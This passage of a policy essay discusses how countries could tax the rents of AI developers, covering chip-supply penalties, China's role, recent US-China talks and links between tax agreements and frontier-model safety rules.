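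Withholding chips could be a stronger penalty. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, Taiwan manufactures them, South Korea supplies much of their memory, and the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A club with these four members could threaten to cut off a tax haven's supply. But doing so would reduce the members' sales and encourage buyers to seek other suppliers. It might also lead other governments to doubt later American claims that chip controls serve national security.

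A club of countries where AI companies have customers could collect substantial revenue even without the United States. The hypothetical company in the previous section earns a rent of $24 billion from sales outside its home country. If the company were American and all its foreign customers' governments taxed that rent at 50%, they would collect $12 billion. The company would keep the other half, so it would have no reason to abandon those markets. The club would have to withstand American tariffs, and it would not help keep development in the United States if the United States introduced its own production-based tax.

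### With and without China

A tax agreement could leave out China if its only purpose were to stop American developers from relocating. A leading American laboratory that moved to China would lose access to the newest American chips, and the US government would almost certainly try to block the move. Chinese developers would also gain few customers from a well-designed rent tax.

China's participation would matter more if a tax left developers short of money to invest. American developers could then lose part of their lead, unless an equal tax delayed Chinese developers by as long. But the Chinese government already subsidises its leading developers, so it could collect the tax and return the money as subsidies. Other countries would have to monitor subsidies as well as tax rates.

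China would also have little to gain from joining at first. Its developers often give their models away and probably earn little rent. It allows few American AI services to operate there, so it couldn't collect much from American companies either. It might agree to a tax that costs it nothing today, but that would be weak evidence of what it would do once its own companies became very profitable.

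Neither the United States nor China is known to have raised taxing AI companies in their 2026 talks. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some joint guardrails, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China Daily's *Forum helps unify global tax systems* (2026) reports that senior tax officials at an October forum called for more international cooperation on the digital economy and AI, a much weaker step than proposing to tax AI rents.

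### Agreement on tax and agreement on safety

Equal taxes remove one reason to move AI development to a country with weaker safety rules, but that country could still let developers skip tests that others require. The United Arab Emirates, for example, applies the 15% minimum tax but has no known binding law on the safety of frontier models.

Even if countries taxed AI rents at the same rate, developers would also keep any incentive they had to move to escape safety rules. Suppose moving would save a company $1 billion a year in compliance costs but cost it the equivalent of $0.6 billion a year, a gain of $0.4 billion before tax. If both countries charged a 50% rent tax and let the company deduct these costs, it would still gain $0.2 billion after tax, so it would move.

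Governments could require members of a tax club to meet common safety standards. This would make membership more valuable for safety, but it would also give countries more reasons to refuse. To check compliance, tax authorities can compare company accounts and already exchange much of the information they need, while safety inspectors would need access to unreleased models and the computers that train them. Governments can negotiate tax and safety agreements separately, and the United States and China might agree on a few safety measures long before they agree on a tax rate.
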